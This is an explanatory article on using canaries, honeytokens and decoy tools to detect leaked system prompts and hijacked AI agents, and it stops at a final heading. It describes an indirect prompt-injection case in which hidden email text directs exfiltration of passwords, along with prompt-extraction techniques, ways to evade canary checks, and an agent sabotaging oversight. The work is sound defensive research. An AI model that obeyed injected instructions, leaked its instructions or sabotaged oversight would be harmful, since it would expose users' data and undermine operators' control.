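# Canaries and honeytokens for detecting leaked instructions and hijacked AI agents

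## What are canaries and honeytokens, and what could they reveal about a language model?

A honeytoken is a fake secret, file or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so its use signals an intrusion or at least a mistake. A canary is a distinctive marker inside a text that lets the owner recognise the text when it turns up where it should not be. Both are decoys, which are things a defender plants so that contact with them raises an alarm. Security teams used decoys against thieves, spies and nosy employees long before language models existed. They now also plant them around language models, especially agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, a file system or a web browser.

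### Canary traps and honeytokens

The canary trap is the older idea. The owner of a sensitive document gives each recipient a slightly different version, so the wording of a leak identifies the copy it came from. The novelist Tom Clancy coined the name in *Patriot Games* (1987), whose hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph and mixes them differently in each of 96 numbered copies. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had already used much the same method for years and called it the "barium meal test".

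Election officials in the Canadian province of Alberta traced a leak this way in April 2026, after a separatist group called the Centurion Project put a searchable database of voters online. Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) explains that the agency adds security features to every copy of the voter list so that it can tell who received which one. Court reporting by CBC News, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists*, adds that each copy contains its own fictitious "salted" names. These names led investigators to the Republican Party of Alberta's copy but did not show how it had leaked. Global News quoted an agency official who did not know whether someone from the party had handed the list over or somebody had picked it up from a desk.

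A honeytoken is a decoy, such as an account or document, that can reveal misuse without a list of suspects. The idea comes from the honeypot, a computer that does no real work and exists for intruders to attack. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of decoys aimed at AI attackers, notes that any interaction with such a machine is suspect because it has no production purpose. In February 2003 the security researcher Lance Spitzner argued for honeypots on a mailing list for intrusion-detection specialists. He said that many organisations faced 5,000 alerts a day, while a honeypot in the same network might produce 5 or 10, most of them worth acting on. On 21 February Augusto Paes de Barros (2003) replied in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS* that accounts and documents could do the same job as machines, and called them "honeytokens". Spitzner (2003) passed the idea on to a second list the same day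 in *HoneyTokens*, describing resources "that no one should be touching".

That July, Spitzner developed the idea in an article for the security company Symantec (2003). In its best-known example, a hospital adds a medical record for a non-existent patient named John F. Kennedy to its database. Keeping track of which of hundreds of employees may open which of thousands of real records is laborious, but nobody has a legitimate reason to open the fake one. Another example combines the honeytoken with the canary trap. The defender leaves a message in each executive's mailbox with a different login for a fake financial server. If an intruder tries one of the logins, the defender learns that somebody is reading executives' mail and which executive's mail it is.

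This works only if nobody has a legitimate reason to touch the object, and it is easy to be wrong about that. Within two months of naming the honeytoken, Paes de Barros (2003) warned in *Honeytokens and detection* that any program that reads a whole database table will read the fake rows too and set off the alarm. Current honeytokens have the same problem. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Lenny Zeltser recommends fake cloud access keys, documents, host names and web addresses, along with a fake tool server in an AI agent's configuration file. The web addresses cause the most false alarms, because people click on links and indexing software fetches them automatically.

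### Why outsiders can give an agent orders

A chatbot answers questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes agents that can also write and run code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications. The operator, who sets up the agent, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the user's messages. The user adds a request, and the agent then works in a loop. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. The system prompt, the request, tool results and the model's own earlier steps make up the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output.

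The model receives its context as one continuous stream of tokens, or word fragments, with labels marking which parts came from the operator, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that these labels should carry privilege. The model should put the system prompt above the user, and treat tool results as information rather than commands. Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions despite these rules. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview.

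The title refers to an older attack in which people type database commands into the fields of a web form. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's input arrives, so the database never treats the input as a command. This does not work for language models because, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the database language SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and natural language has none. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and add warnings, which helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) does not count these as a hard security boundary. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

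To find the cause, Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations. They used identical passages under different labels so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. Then they labelled an entire short conversation as user text. The probes still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and 2% of being user text, so the style had outweighed the label. This kind of confusion also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion to 70% where they showed the most.

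There is a mathematical version of the argument too. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an ideal observer who sees one internal representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\right)$$

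where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both kinds of text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. At the model's input the overlap is certain, since a word like "the" gets the same vector wherever it occurs. Deeper in the network, where the surrounding words have altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it, so much of the weight falls on measurements like those of Ye and colleagues. The theorem rules out a perfect defence inside the model. It does not tell anyone how often a particular model will fall for a particular attack, and it exempts designs in which separate software decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

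*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that even a model that never followed an outsider's instructions could go wrong, because false data can still end up in its tool calls. Operators therefore have reason to monitor what their agents do as well as what the agents read. Most decoy alarms monitor what agents do. They run in ordinary software outside the model, so a text search or log entry works the same way however the model has interpreted its context.

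### One attack, four decoys

Suppose an assistant handles email for an office manager called Dana. It has tools to read messages, search Dana's files and send mail. Dana asks for a summary of the unread messages, so the assistant calls the reading tool, which adds eleven messages to its context. One of them, from a stranger, ends with white text on a white background. The text contains an instruction to search the files for passwords and send any results to an outside address before summarising. If the model treats this instruction as a request from Dana, it runs the search, sends the mail and then writes the summary. Dana still receives a good summary, but the agent has been hijacked, meaning that it has carried out an attacker's instruction instead of its assigned task or, as here, in addition to it.

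The operator could have set four decoys.

- A prompt canary would sit in the system prompt. It is a unique string with no function, say `HERON-7Q4X-2291`, and the alarm goes off when a scanner finds it in the assistant's output, including the text of outgoing mail. In this attack it would probably stay silent, because the stranger asked for passwords and not for the system prompt.
- A canary instruction would also sit in the system prompt, but it is an order with a known correct response, such as "begin every summary with the word cedar". The alarm goes off when the word is missing. An agent that had abandoned Dana's task would probably have dropped the word as well. This one finished the task, so the word may well be there.
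- A decoy tool would sit in the tool list beside the real ones, under a name like `export_saved_passwords`. No task of Dana's requires it, and any call to it raises the alarm. An agent looking for passwords might well choose it, or it might go straight to the file search, as the stranger's text suggests.
- A fake credential would sit among Dana's files, and this is the decoy most likely to work here. The search finds it and the mail carries it out. A filter on outgoing mail could recognise it at once. Failing that, the alarm goes off when the stranger tries to log in with it, perhaps days later. Reading the file should not trigger anything, since Dana might ask for a search of the same folder for good reasons.

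Researchers also plant canaries in training data to measure how much text a model memorises, which is a different device with a different purpose.

### What an alarm could mean

Four kinds of problem can trigger an alarm, and a defender has to tell them apart because they call for different decoys and responses.

Instruction leakage is the disclosure of the system prompt or other private instructions. It may happen because a user asks for them in a clever way, with no hijacked agent involved. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. An agent can do this, as Dana's did, but so can someone who breaks into the systems of the company that runs the model. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes seeding two million prompts with canary tokens and finding three breaches at AI providers. Hijacking can occur without leakage or exfiltration. For example,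 a stranger's email could make the assistant delete next week's appointments without revealing any private information.

In a covert change of goal, an agent appears to do its assigned work while pursuing some other aim, possibly with no outsider involved. *AutoHoney*, a study from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an agent that sabotages an oversight mechanism under the pretense of tidying up a program's code. Decoys are harder to interpret for covert goal changes than in the other cases. If an agent logs in with a fake administrator password, its use of the password doesn't establish why it did so. The agent could have a hidden aim, but it could also be following an injected instruction or trying to finish its task after being denied access.

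Contact with a honeytoken didn't establish a human suspect's motive either. Spitzner warned in an article for Symantec that a confused employee could set off an alarm as easily as a thief, and that investigators would need other tools to establish intent. He also said that honeytokens are not designed to prevent attacks. In Dana's case, an alarm at the stranger's login attempt comes after the stranger has already obtained the real passwords along with the fake one. To stop an attack, the operator has to connect the alarm to something that can interrupt it. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) reports detecting and stopping agents that exceed their scope by combining honeytokens with inference hooks, added software that can intervene while the model is running. The hooks, not the honeytokens, stop the agents. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing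 is wrong, because a decoy registers only the activity that touches it. Spitzner called this limitation a limited view in *Honeypots* (2003).

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the operator of Dana's assistant tests a set of decoys on 200 attack attempts and 1,000 harmless runs, with these invented results:

| Runs | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
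| Attack failed | 32 | 148 | 180 |
| Harmless | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. It is 18 out of 20 (90%) for successful attacks and 50 out of 200 (25%) for all attempts. The 32 alarms in the middle row could come from agents that called a decoy tool but never completed what the attacker wanted. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm, here 5 out of 1,000 (0.5%). Precision is the share of alarms that real attacks cause, here 50 out of 55 (91%).

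The two detection rates differ by about as much in real tests. *AgentShield* (2026), a system that combines decoy tools, fake credentials and checks on tool inputs, caught between 90.7% and 100% of successful attacks on commercial models, but between 25.8% and 36.5% of all attempts. Current models ignore most injected instructions even without such a system, and an agent that ignores them usually has no reason to use a decoy. Many of the misses in the lower figure are therefore attacks that did no harm. The higher figure is closer to what an operator wants to know, but it is based on far fewer cases, because at most about one attempt in ten succeeded.

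Small samples affect false-alarm rates as well. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) added a new text-matching detector (not a decoy) to an existing filter, and the false-alarm rate on 339 harmless samples rose from 0.9% to 3.8%, or from 3 false alarms to 13. Precision needs even more care because it depends on the mix of attacks and harmless runs as well as on the decoy. The 91% in the table assumes one attack for every five harmless runs, and it falls as attacks become rarer.

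## How well have decoys caught human intruders and insiders?

To calculate a detection rate, a tester must know how many attacks took place, including those that raised no alarm. Organisations that plant decoys in working systems rarely know this, so most of the evidence from before language-model agents comes from experiments in which researchers recruited the intruders. Researchers reported 100% detection in three of these experiments, but they counted something different in each.

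### Decoy documents

The first trial had a much less impressive result. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) describes a system built at Columbia University that generates fake tax forms, receipts and similar files containing logins for email, university and bank accounts that the researchers monitor. The system was meant to catch dishonest insiders, but insider attacks are too rare for a field trial at a university, so the researchers put baited Linux machines on the campus network and waited for outsiders. The first to arrive were automated password guessers designed only to add the machines to networks of hijacked computers. The researchers then posted addresses, usernames and passwords for the machines on web forums and chat channels, worded as if a novice had given them away.

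Twenty visitors came in the first week. Almost all of them opened decoys among their first few files, which had names like "stolen passwords" and "credit card". Reading a file did not raise an alarm in this trial, but using a login from it did, and five visitors used one. That 25% is not really a detection rate, because some of the visitors were just curious and Bowen and colleagues had no good way of telling how many.

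They also tested beacons, which are hidden elements that contact a server when somebody opens a document. Internet users opened test files on their own computers, and the beacon contacted the server in 21 of 26 openings. Four of the five failures happened in programs other than Adobe's and Microsoft's. A beacon works only if the program runs a script or fetches a remote image, and many programs do neither.

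Ben Salem and Stolfo (2011), also at Columbia, addressed the uncertainty about motives by assigning motives to the participants. Each participant had 15 minutes at an absent co-worker's computer. Forty played thieves looking for information they could turn into money, and none knew that the computer contained decoys. It held more than 100,000 files, including at least 80 with real personal information and between 10 and 40 decoys. A sensor on the computer raised an alarm whenever someone opened, copied or compressed a decoy, so detection did not depend on the program that displayed it.

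To measure false alarms, 52 computer science students planted decoys on their own computers and carried on as usual for about a week. Ben Salem (2012) gives the results of both studies in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, a doctoral thesis:

| Decoys planted | Accidental touches by 13 owners in a week | Touches by 10 intruders | Average time to an intruder's first touch |
|---|---|---|---|
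| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 71 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 96 | 1.3 minutes |

All 40 intruders touched a decoy within ten minutes, and 17 did so within the first minute. Forty people is enough to rule out a mediocre detector. If the true chance of catching such an intruder within ten minutes were 90%, the chance of catching all 40 would be

$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015$$

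so the true chance is very probably above 90%. That applies to people like these, who were unsuspecting, short of time and looking for personal information.

Two intruders went undetected for ten minutes even though their computers had 30 and 40 decoys. One was interested in online banking and ignored the documents folder, where most of the decoys were. The other guessed that anything important would be among the administrator's files. Location made a large difference. Nine of the 40 locations never caught anyone, while a decoy in another location attracted 28 intruders, and no owner who used that location touched it by accident. The three decoys that intruders were most likely to open were all in folders on the desktop. One was a medical test result, and intruders were more likely to open it than payment receipts stored elsewhere, even though they were after money. Ben Salem concludes that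 how easy a decoy is to find matters more than how tempting its contents are. About 88% of the touches came from browsing through folders and 12% from a search tool.

The same study also compared people with different motives. Ten people were given a harmless reason to use the co-worker's computer, ten were given no particular reason, and ten played thieves, all with 30 decoys in place. The thieves touched an average of nine decoys each, and the other two groups touched almost none. A single touch can come from a confused employee, as Spitzner noted, but nine touches in 15 minutes are harder to explain as confusion.

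Owners set off less than one false alarm per person per week. Touches rose to 24 with 40 decoys, though one person caused nine of those touches. Some probably came from software, since media players open every file in a music folder to check whether it is music. The owners had also placed and named the decoys themselves, which most employees would not have done. One student, for example, named a file `TaxReturnSylvia.pdf` and knew nobody named Sylvia. People who had not chosen the decoys would probably have opened more of them.

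Ben Salem also combined the decoys with a program that learned how each owner normally searched for files. The program alone wrongly flagged 1.12% of normal activity. Checking its alerts against the decoy alarms reduced that to 0.77%.

### Bankers and fake loans

An impostor has no legitimate reason to use the computer, so almost any contact with a decoy is suspicious. Employees who misuse data they are allowed to see are harder to catch. Shabtai and colleagues studied them in *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016). Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *WiP*, a review of deception methods. Students played bankers who approved loan requests. They earned a commission on each loan they approved for the bank, and a larger one if they misused the data and referred the customer to a private lender. The researchers added fake requests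 that promised large commissions. Handling a fake request was part of the job, so only a private referral could count as misuse.

Landsborough and colleagues write that, with fakes making up 20% of the list, the experiment detected 100% of the loans that bankers referred privately. They do not define "detected". A fake loan sets off an alarm only when it is itself referred, so the decoys could not have directly detected referrals of real customers. The figure makes more sense if it refers to bankers rather than loans, meaning that every banker who referred loans privately had referred at least one fake, and the alarm then led to that banker's other referrals.

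Some arithmetic shows that this is plausible. If a banker refers $n$ loans at random from a long list in which 20% are fake, the chance that at least one of them is fake is

$$1 - 0.8^{n}$$

which is 20% for one referral, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The bankers did not choose at random, and the fakes offered the kind of commission that a dishonest banker would look for, so the real chances were probably higher. On this reading the decoys are good at catching habitual offenders and much worse at catching someone who refers a single customer. A rate counted per loan and a rate counted per banker would look very different, and a company that wanted to warn every affected customer would need the first.

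Shabtai and colleagues also told some participants beforehand that the database contained honeytokens and that the researchers would monitor them. To the researchers' surprise, these participants behaved no differently from the rest. This may be partly because they couldn't identify the honeytokens to avoid them. In a separate experiment, people found it hard to tell automatically generated fake records from real ones. The warning also didn't deter anybody, but the participants were students playing for commissions, who had much less to lose than bank employees.

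### Professional attackers who expect a trap

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) studied how decoys worked against people closer to practised intruders than students are in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. They analysed data from 123 professional red-teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. The designers of the experiment describe it in *The Tularosa Study* (2019) as the largest of its kind to their knowledge.

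Each red-teamer spent a day attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. Some participants' copies also had 50 decoy machines, which answered scans much as real ones would but could not be broken into. Some participants read a warning that "there may be deception on the network." In total, 35 people had neither decoys nor a warning, 28 had only the warning, 30 had only decoys and 30 had both.

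All 60 people who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before they reported breaking into a real machine. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because a single packet of network traffic sent to a decoy counted as an alarm, and anyone who scans a whole network sends packets to every machine on it. Participants who were not warned about the decoys set off more than 12,000 alarms each on average. On a real network, legitimate software that scans for machines would also set off these alarms. The simulated network had no ordinary users, so the experiment could not measure how often that would happen.

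An attempt to log in to a decoy is better evidence of an attack. Of the people who faced decoys, 22 without the warning and 11 with it tried at least once to log in to one. An operator who relied only on login alarms would have missed about a quarter of the people without the warning and nearly two thirds of those with it.

Warned participants set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned ones, and they aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys. Some seem to have spent time looking for the deception. "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception", one wrote. That participant was the only one to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for decoys.

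Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take these results as evidence that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. They see the drop in login attempts as a sign that the warned group made less progress. It could also mean that the warning made people careful about the action that would most clearly have given them away, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures and reported only the statistically significant differences.

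The decoys seemed to protect the real machines by wasting the attackers' time. Just over half of the commands that included a machine's address were aimed at decoys. Thirteen of the 63 people on networks without decoys copied valuable files, compared with 6 of the 60 on networks with them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The warning alone had no significant effect, although one participant on a network without decoys complained that it was "filled with deception". The participants faced no defenders and no risk of arrest, so they had less reason to be careful than criminals would.

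*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an earlier and much smaller trial that shows how attackers behave when they know more about decoys. A team of three red-teamers attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, they knew nothing about the decoys and aimed 83% of their exploits (attempts to use a flaw to take over a machine) at them, although only 19% of the machines were decoys. When exploits failed, they blamed their typing or their tools. The second time, they knew about the decoys and became more cautious, but still could not pick them out. The third time, the researchers told them about decoys that did not exist, and they confidently identified some real machines as fake.

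For the last attempt, the team received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. They still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they now knew what set off an alarm and avoided detection. This slowed them down, because they had to go back to older methods and stop sending packets. We can't estimate a reliable detection rate from one team that learned from each round. Even so, knowing how the alarm worked helped this team far more than knowing that decoys existed, which is a problem for any defence whose manual is public.

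### A false password the thief has to choose

The red-teamers could in principle leave the decoys alone. A scheme for protecting stolen passwords makes this much harder. Websites normally store a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. Once the thief has a match, logging in looks the same as a login by the real user. Juels and Rivest (2013) propose in *Honeywords* to store false passwords next to the real one. With their recommended list of 20, it works like this:

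1. When Dana chooses a password, the site generates 19 false ones and stores the hashes of all 20 in an order that does not reveal the real one.
2. The site sends the position of the real password, say 13, to a separate and well-protected server, the honeychecker. The site does not keep the number.
3. When somebody tries to log in as Dana, the site hashes the password they typed. If the result matches none of the 20 hashes, the password is simply wrong.
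4. If it matches one, the site sends that position to the honeychecker. Position 13 is correct. Any other position raises an alarm, because Dana has never seen the false passwords and is unlikely to type one by accident.

After an alarm, the operator can block the login, lock the account, or let the thief into a fake system and watch. The honeychecker stores only positions, so somebody who breaks into only that system learns no passwords. If a thief steals both the positions and the password file, honeywords no longer add any protection.

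Suppose the thief has recovered all 20 passwords and cannot tell which is real. The chance of choosing correctly is 1 in 20, or 5%, and the chance of setting off the alarm is 95%. More generally, Juels and Rivest write $\varepsilon$ for the best chance that any thief could have of choosing the real password. A thief who tries to log in then sets off the alarm with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the choices for different accounts are independent, the chance of getting into $m$ accounts without a single alarm is at most

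$$\varepsilon^{m}$$

If a thief has a 5% chance of picking the real password from among the false ones ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), they get into two accounts unnoticed once in 400 attempts. The scheme remains useful even when the false passwords are poor. If the thief could pick the real one 75% of the time, the chance of getting into ten accounts without an alarm would be under 6%. Juels and Rivest similarly argue that a 25% chance of detection per attempt could be enough to reveal that somebody is exploiting a stolen file.

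The 95% is a calculation, unlike the results from Columbia and Tularosa, which came from trials. It assumes that the false passwords look as plausible as real ones, but later researchers found ways to tell them apart. It also assumes that the thief copied the file and left. An intruder who stays in the system could watch Dana type the real password or tamper with the login check. Anyone who learns a false password can also set off the alarm on purpose.

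### From people to agents

The finding that a decoy must lie in the intruder's path should hold for agents, but agents take different paths. The best locations at Columbia were desktop folders, where people came across the decoys while browsing. An agent finds things through its tool list, directory listings and searches, so a decoy for an agent is conspicuous if a likely search returns it. In Dana's case, the stranger's text instructed the assistant to search for passwords. A fake credential in a file that the search does not match would be useless, however prominent the file is on Dana's screen. Beacons are also a doubtful choice for agents. A tool that extracts plain text from a document does not need to run its scripts or load its images, so it would probably fail to trigger the beacon, like the programs that failed in the Columbia tests. Sensors that record access to the file, or checks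 on the use of a fake login, avoid this problem.

Decoys need to cover different targets because intruders want different things. The two intruders who avoided detection longest at Columbia did so because they were looking where few decoys had been planted. Similarly, an operator who plants only fake passwords will miss an injected instruction to delete appointments. The decoys also need to differ from each other. Bowen and colleagues point out that if a hundred decoys contain the same sentence, an attacker can find them all with one search. This is at least as serious with agents, because an attacker who recognises the pattern can include it in the injected text and tell the agent to avoid anything that matches.

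Intruders' curiosity is the part of these results that applies least well to AI agents. The Columbia intruders touched an average of about eight decoys each, because most of them explored a computer they did not know. A hijacked agent may have exact directions. If the stranger's email names the file to send, the assistant can fetch it without touching a decoy. Agents can also open decoys for innocent reasons. An assistant that reads a whole folder to summarise it behaves like the media players that opened every file in the music folder, and unlike the owners, it does not know which files are fake. The operator could give it a list of the fakes, but the list would then be in the agent's context, and an attacker might get the agent to reveal it. The loan experiment suggests a better arrangement, in which the agent can read the fake record freely and only a forbidden use of it raises the alarm.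 Honeywords work the same way, since a system can store false passwords safely and raise the alarm only when someone submits one.

Researchers testing agents can run the same attack thousands of times and record how each run ended, whereas the Tularosa researchers had to hire every attacker for the day. These are still attacks that the researchers chose. A company with decoys in its working systems can count and investigate the alarms, but it has no list of the intrusions that never touched a decoy, and none of these studies of human intruders found a way to produce one.

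## Can a marker in the system prompt reveal that the instructions have leaked?

System prompts leak often. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that 1,064 of 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms disclosed their system prompts, with rates by platform between 81% and 93.5%. When the researchers could not ask the developer for confirmation, they counted a leak if the same attack produced consistent text in at least 7 of 10 attempts and two reviewers agreed. The total may therefore include some instructions that a model invented consistently. A system prompt can contain business rules, safety restrictions and tool descriptions, which help anyone who wants to copy the application or plan a further attack on it.

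### A random string and a text search

Two open-source tools from 2023 provide ready-made prompt canaries: Rebuff, which Pienaar and Anver (2023) describe in *Rebuff*, and Vigil. Both work in much the same way:

1. The software generates a random string of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). By default Rebuff uses 8 digits and Vigil uses 16.
2. It puts punctuation marks around the string and places it at the start of the system prompt.
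3. The model answers the user as usual, and the software searches the answer for the string.
4. If the string is there, the software raises an alarm. It can also save the user's message in a database of known attacks, so that a filter recognises similar messages later.

Accidental matches are very unlikely because there are $16^8$, or about 4.3 billion, possible strings of eight hexadecimal digits. Even an answer made up of 4,000 random hexadecimal digits would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing the right string.

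Rebuff's developers call it a prototype, and Munirathinam notes that they archived the project in May 2025. Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts* describes the tool as experimental.

Suppose the system prompt of Dana's assistant begins with `HERON-7Q4X-2291` and continues: "You manage Dana's email. Never send messages from the legal department to outside addresses." A stranger's email asks the assistant for its instructions, and the assistant replies. Here are three possible replies:

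| Reply | Alarm? | Does the stranger learn the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| "HERON-7Q4X-2291 You manage Dana's email. Never send messages from the legal department to outside addresses." | Yes | Yes |
| "I look after Dana's inbox, but I can't share anything from legal outside the company." | No | Yes |
| "You manage Dana's email. Never send messages from the legal department to outside addresses." | No | Yes |

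A string search predictably misses a paraphrase. The last reply is a bigger problem for the design because the assistant copied its instructions word for word and left out only the marker.

### A test with 11,000 leaks

Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested both tools in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, using an assistant they built with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer questions about stored documents. They wrote messages designed to extract its system prompt. In some, they asked for the instructions directly. In others, they told the model to ignore earlier orders, inserted long runs of repeated characters, demanded a reply that began by agreeing, or disguised the request with altered spelling. They combined these techniques into 11 types of attack, with 1,000 messages each. They kept only messages that had reliably extracted the prompt in trial runs, so their detection rates are close to rates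 for successful attacks.

| Check | Position of the marker | Detection rate, by type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vigil, default | Before the instructions | 0% for all types |
| Vigil, modified | Between two sentences of the instructions | 0% for all types |
| Rebuff, default | Before the instructions | 0% to 1% |
| Rebuff, modified | After the instructions, with an explanation | 41% to 94% |

Gakh and Bahsi write that neither default check detected any leaks, although their results table gives Rebuff a 1% detection rate for four types of attack. The model had disclosed its instructions but left out the marker. They suggest that it did not treat the marker as part of the "initial prompt" or "system instructions" that the attacks asked for. The punctuation around the marker probably made this worse, because programmers use similar marks around comments, which are notes that a computer ignores.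 Manual tests suggested that the model treated Vigil's marker as a comment even in the middle of the instructions.

The modified version of Rebuff tells the model that it has a secret, which it should include in its reply only if somebody asks for the secret or for the system instructions. This raised the average detection rate across the 11 types of attack to 72%. The check was least effective against the simplest attacks, detecting 41% of direct requests and 42% of direct requests in altered spelling. It also seems to have caused false alarms. With this check, Rebuff flagged 34 of 1,000 harmless messages, and its other three detectors could account for at most 28, so the modified check caused at least six if the published figures are consistent.

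The change also means the alarm works only if the model writes the string. An attacker who knows about the added instruction could ask for everything except the string.

GPT-3.5 was already old when the study appeared. The same messages extracted the prompt only about 2% of the time from GPT-4o and 19% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also old now. A newer model may or may not copy the marker more faithfully. Before relying on the canary, operators can test this by extracting their own system prompt in several ways and checking whether the marker comes out with it.

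### Comparing the output with the whole prompt

Gakh and Bahsi suggest an alternative that needs no marker. The software already has the system prompt, so it can search each answer for pieces of it. For example, it could divide the prompt into overlapping runs of five words and raise an alarm when an answer contains any of them. This would catch the third reply in Dana's example. The search takes more computation than looking for one short string, since prompts and answers can both run to thousands of characters, but it doesn't depend on the model repeating a marker.

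The system prompt's own text is a less distinctive sign of a leak than a random string. A random string wouldn't appear in a normal answer, but a system prompt often contains phrases that the assistant is supposed to use, such as a greeting or a refund policy. An operator who checks for the prompt's text has to exclude those phrases or require a longer match, which is easier to avoid.

Both methods still look for particular characters, so they fail when the model gives the same information in different characters. Translation replaces nearly all the words, and encoding writes the same text in other symbols. A summary keeps the rules without their wording and usually omits the marker, which has no meaning to summarise. An attacker can also obtain the prompt in pieces over many replies, none of which contains enough of it to match. Defenders can decode common encodings and search a whole conversation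 at once, but Gakh and Bahsi expect a capable model to be able to apply more transformations than a detector can reverse.

Software can instead compare the meanings of the prompt and the answer, which can catch paraphrases. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measures how close the two embeddings are. However, an assistant that follows its instructions will often discuss the same subjects as the instructions, so similar meaning is weaker evidence of a leak than a shared random string.

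### Looking inside the model

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, compared these methods with a detector that examines the model before it writes anything. They studied the theft of passwords and access keys from an agent's context, not the theft of system prompts, but the detectors face the same problem of disguised output. (The paper also describes a honeytoken generator.)

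They report the results as AUROC, which measures how well a detector's scores separate attacks from harmless runs. If $S_a$ is the score of a randomly chosen attack and $S_h$ the score of a randomly chosen harmless run, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(S_a > S_h) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_a = S_h)$$

A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every harmless run has an AUROC of 1. Unlike the false-alarm rates in the table, AUROC does not depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold, so it is not a detection rate.

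| Method | What it looks for | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | The secret, character for character | 0.73 | 8% |
| Fuzzy matching | Text that nearly matches the secret | 0.80 | 11% |
| Meaning-based matching | Similar embeddings | 0.90 | 9% |
| Activation probe | Unusual internal activity | 0.998 | 1.5% |

For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless runs it correctly ignores. If exact matching worked that way here, its score of 0.73 would correspond to a detection rate of about 54%.

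The probe uses activations, the numbers that a model computes in each layer as it processes text. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so its activations at the position of a password cannot reflect a request that comes later. Chauhan and Revankar therefore take activations from the end of the prompt, after both the password and the request. For each of the last quarter of the layers, they measure how far these activations are from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts:

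$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(z_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $z_i$ is an activation on the new prompt, $\mu_i$ is its average on harmless prompts and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance there, with a small constant added for stability. A deviation counts for more if that activation normally varies little. A small neural network then combines the distances from the different layers into one score. The network computes this score before the model outputs its first word, so it does not matter whether the model then writes the password plainly or encodes it. The probe also worked on types of encoding that Chauhan and Revankar had left out of its training.

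The comparison is somewhat unfair to the text-matching methods. The probe's task was to separate prompts that seek credentials from harmless ones. As in the AgentShield tests, some attacks that the text searches missed may have done no harm because the model refused the request. A high score from the probe suggests an attempt to obtain the credentials, not a completed leak.

An operator also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide. The table covers a version of the open model Qwen with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other models in the study had between 1.5 and 8 billion, and leading models are far larger. Chauhan and Revankar knew where the credentials were in each prompt and did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. They warn that scores this high need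 independent replication.

### Leaks over many turns

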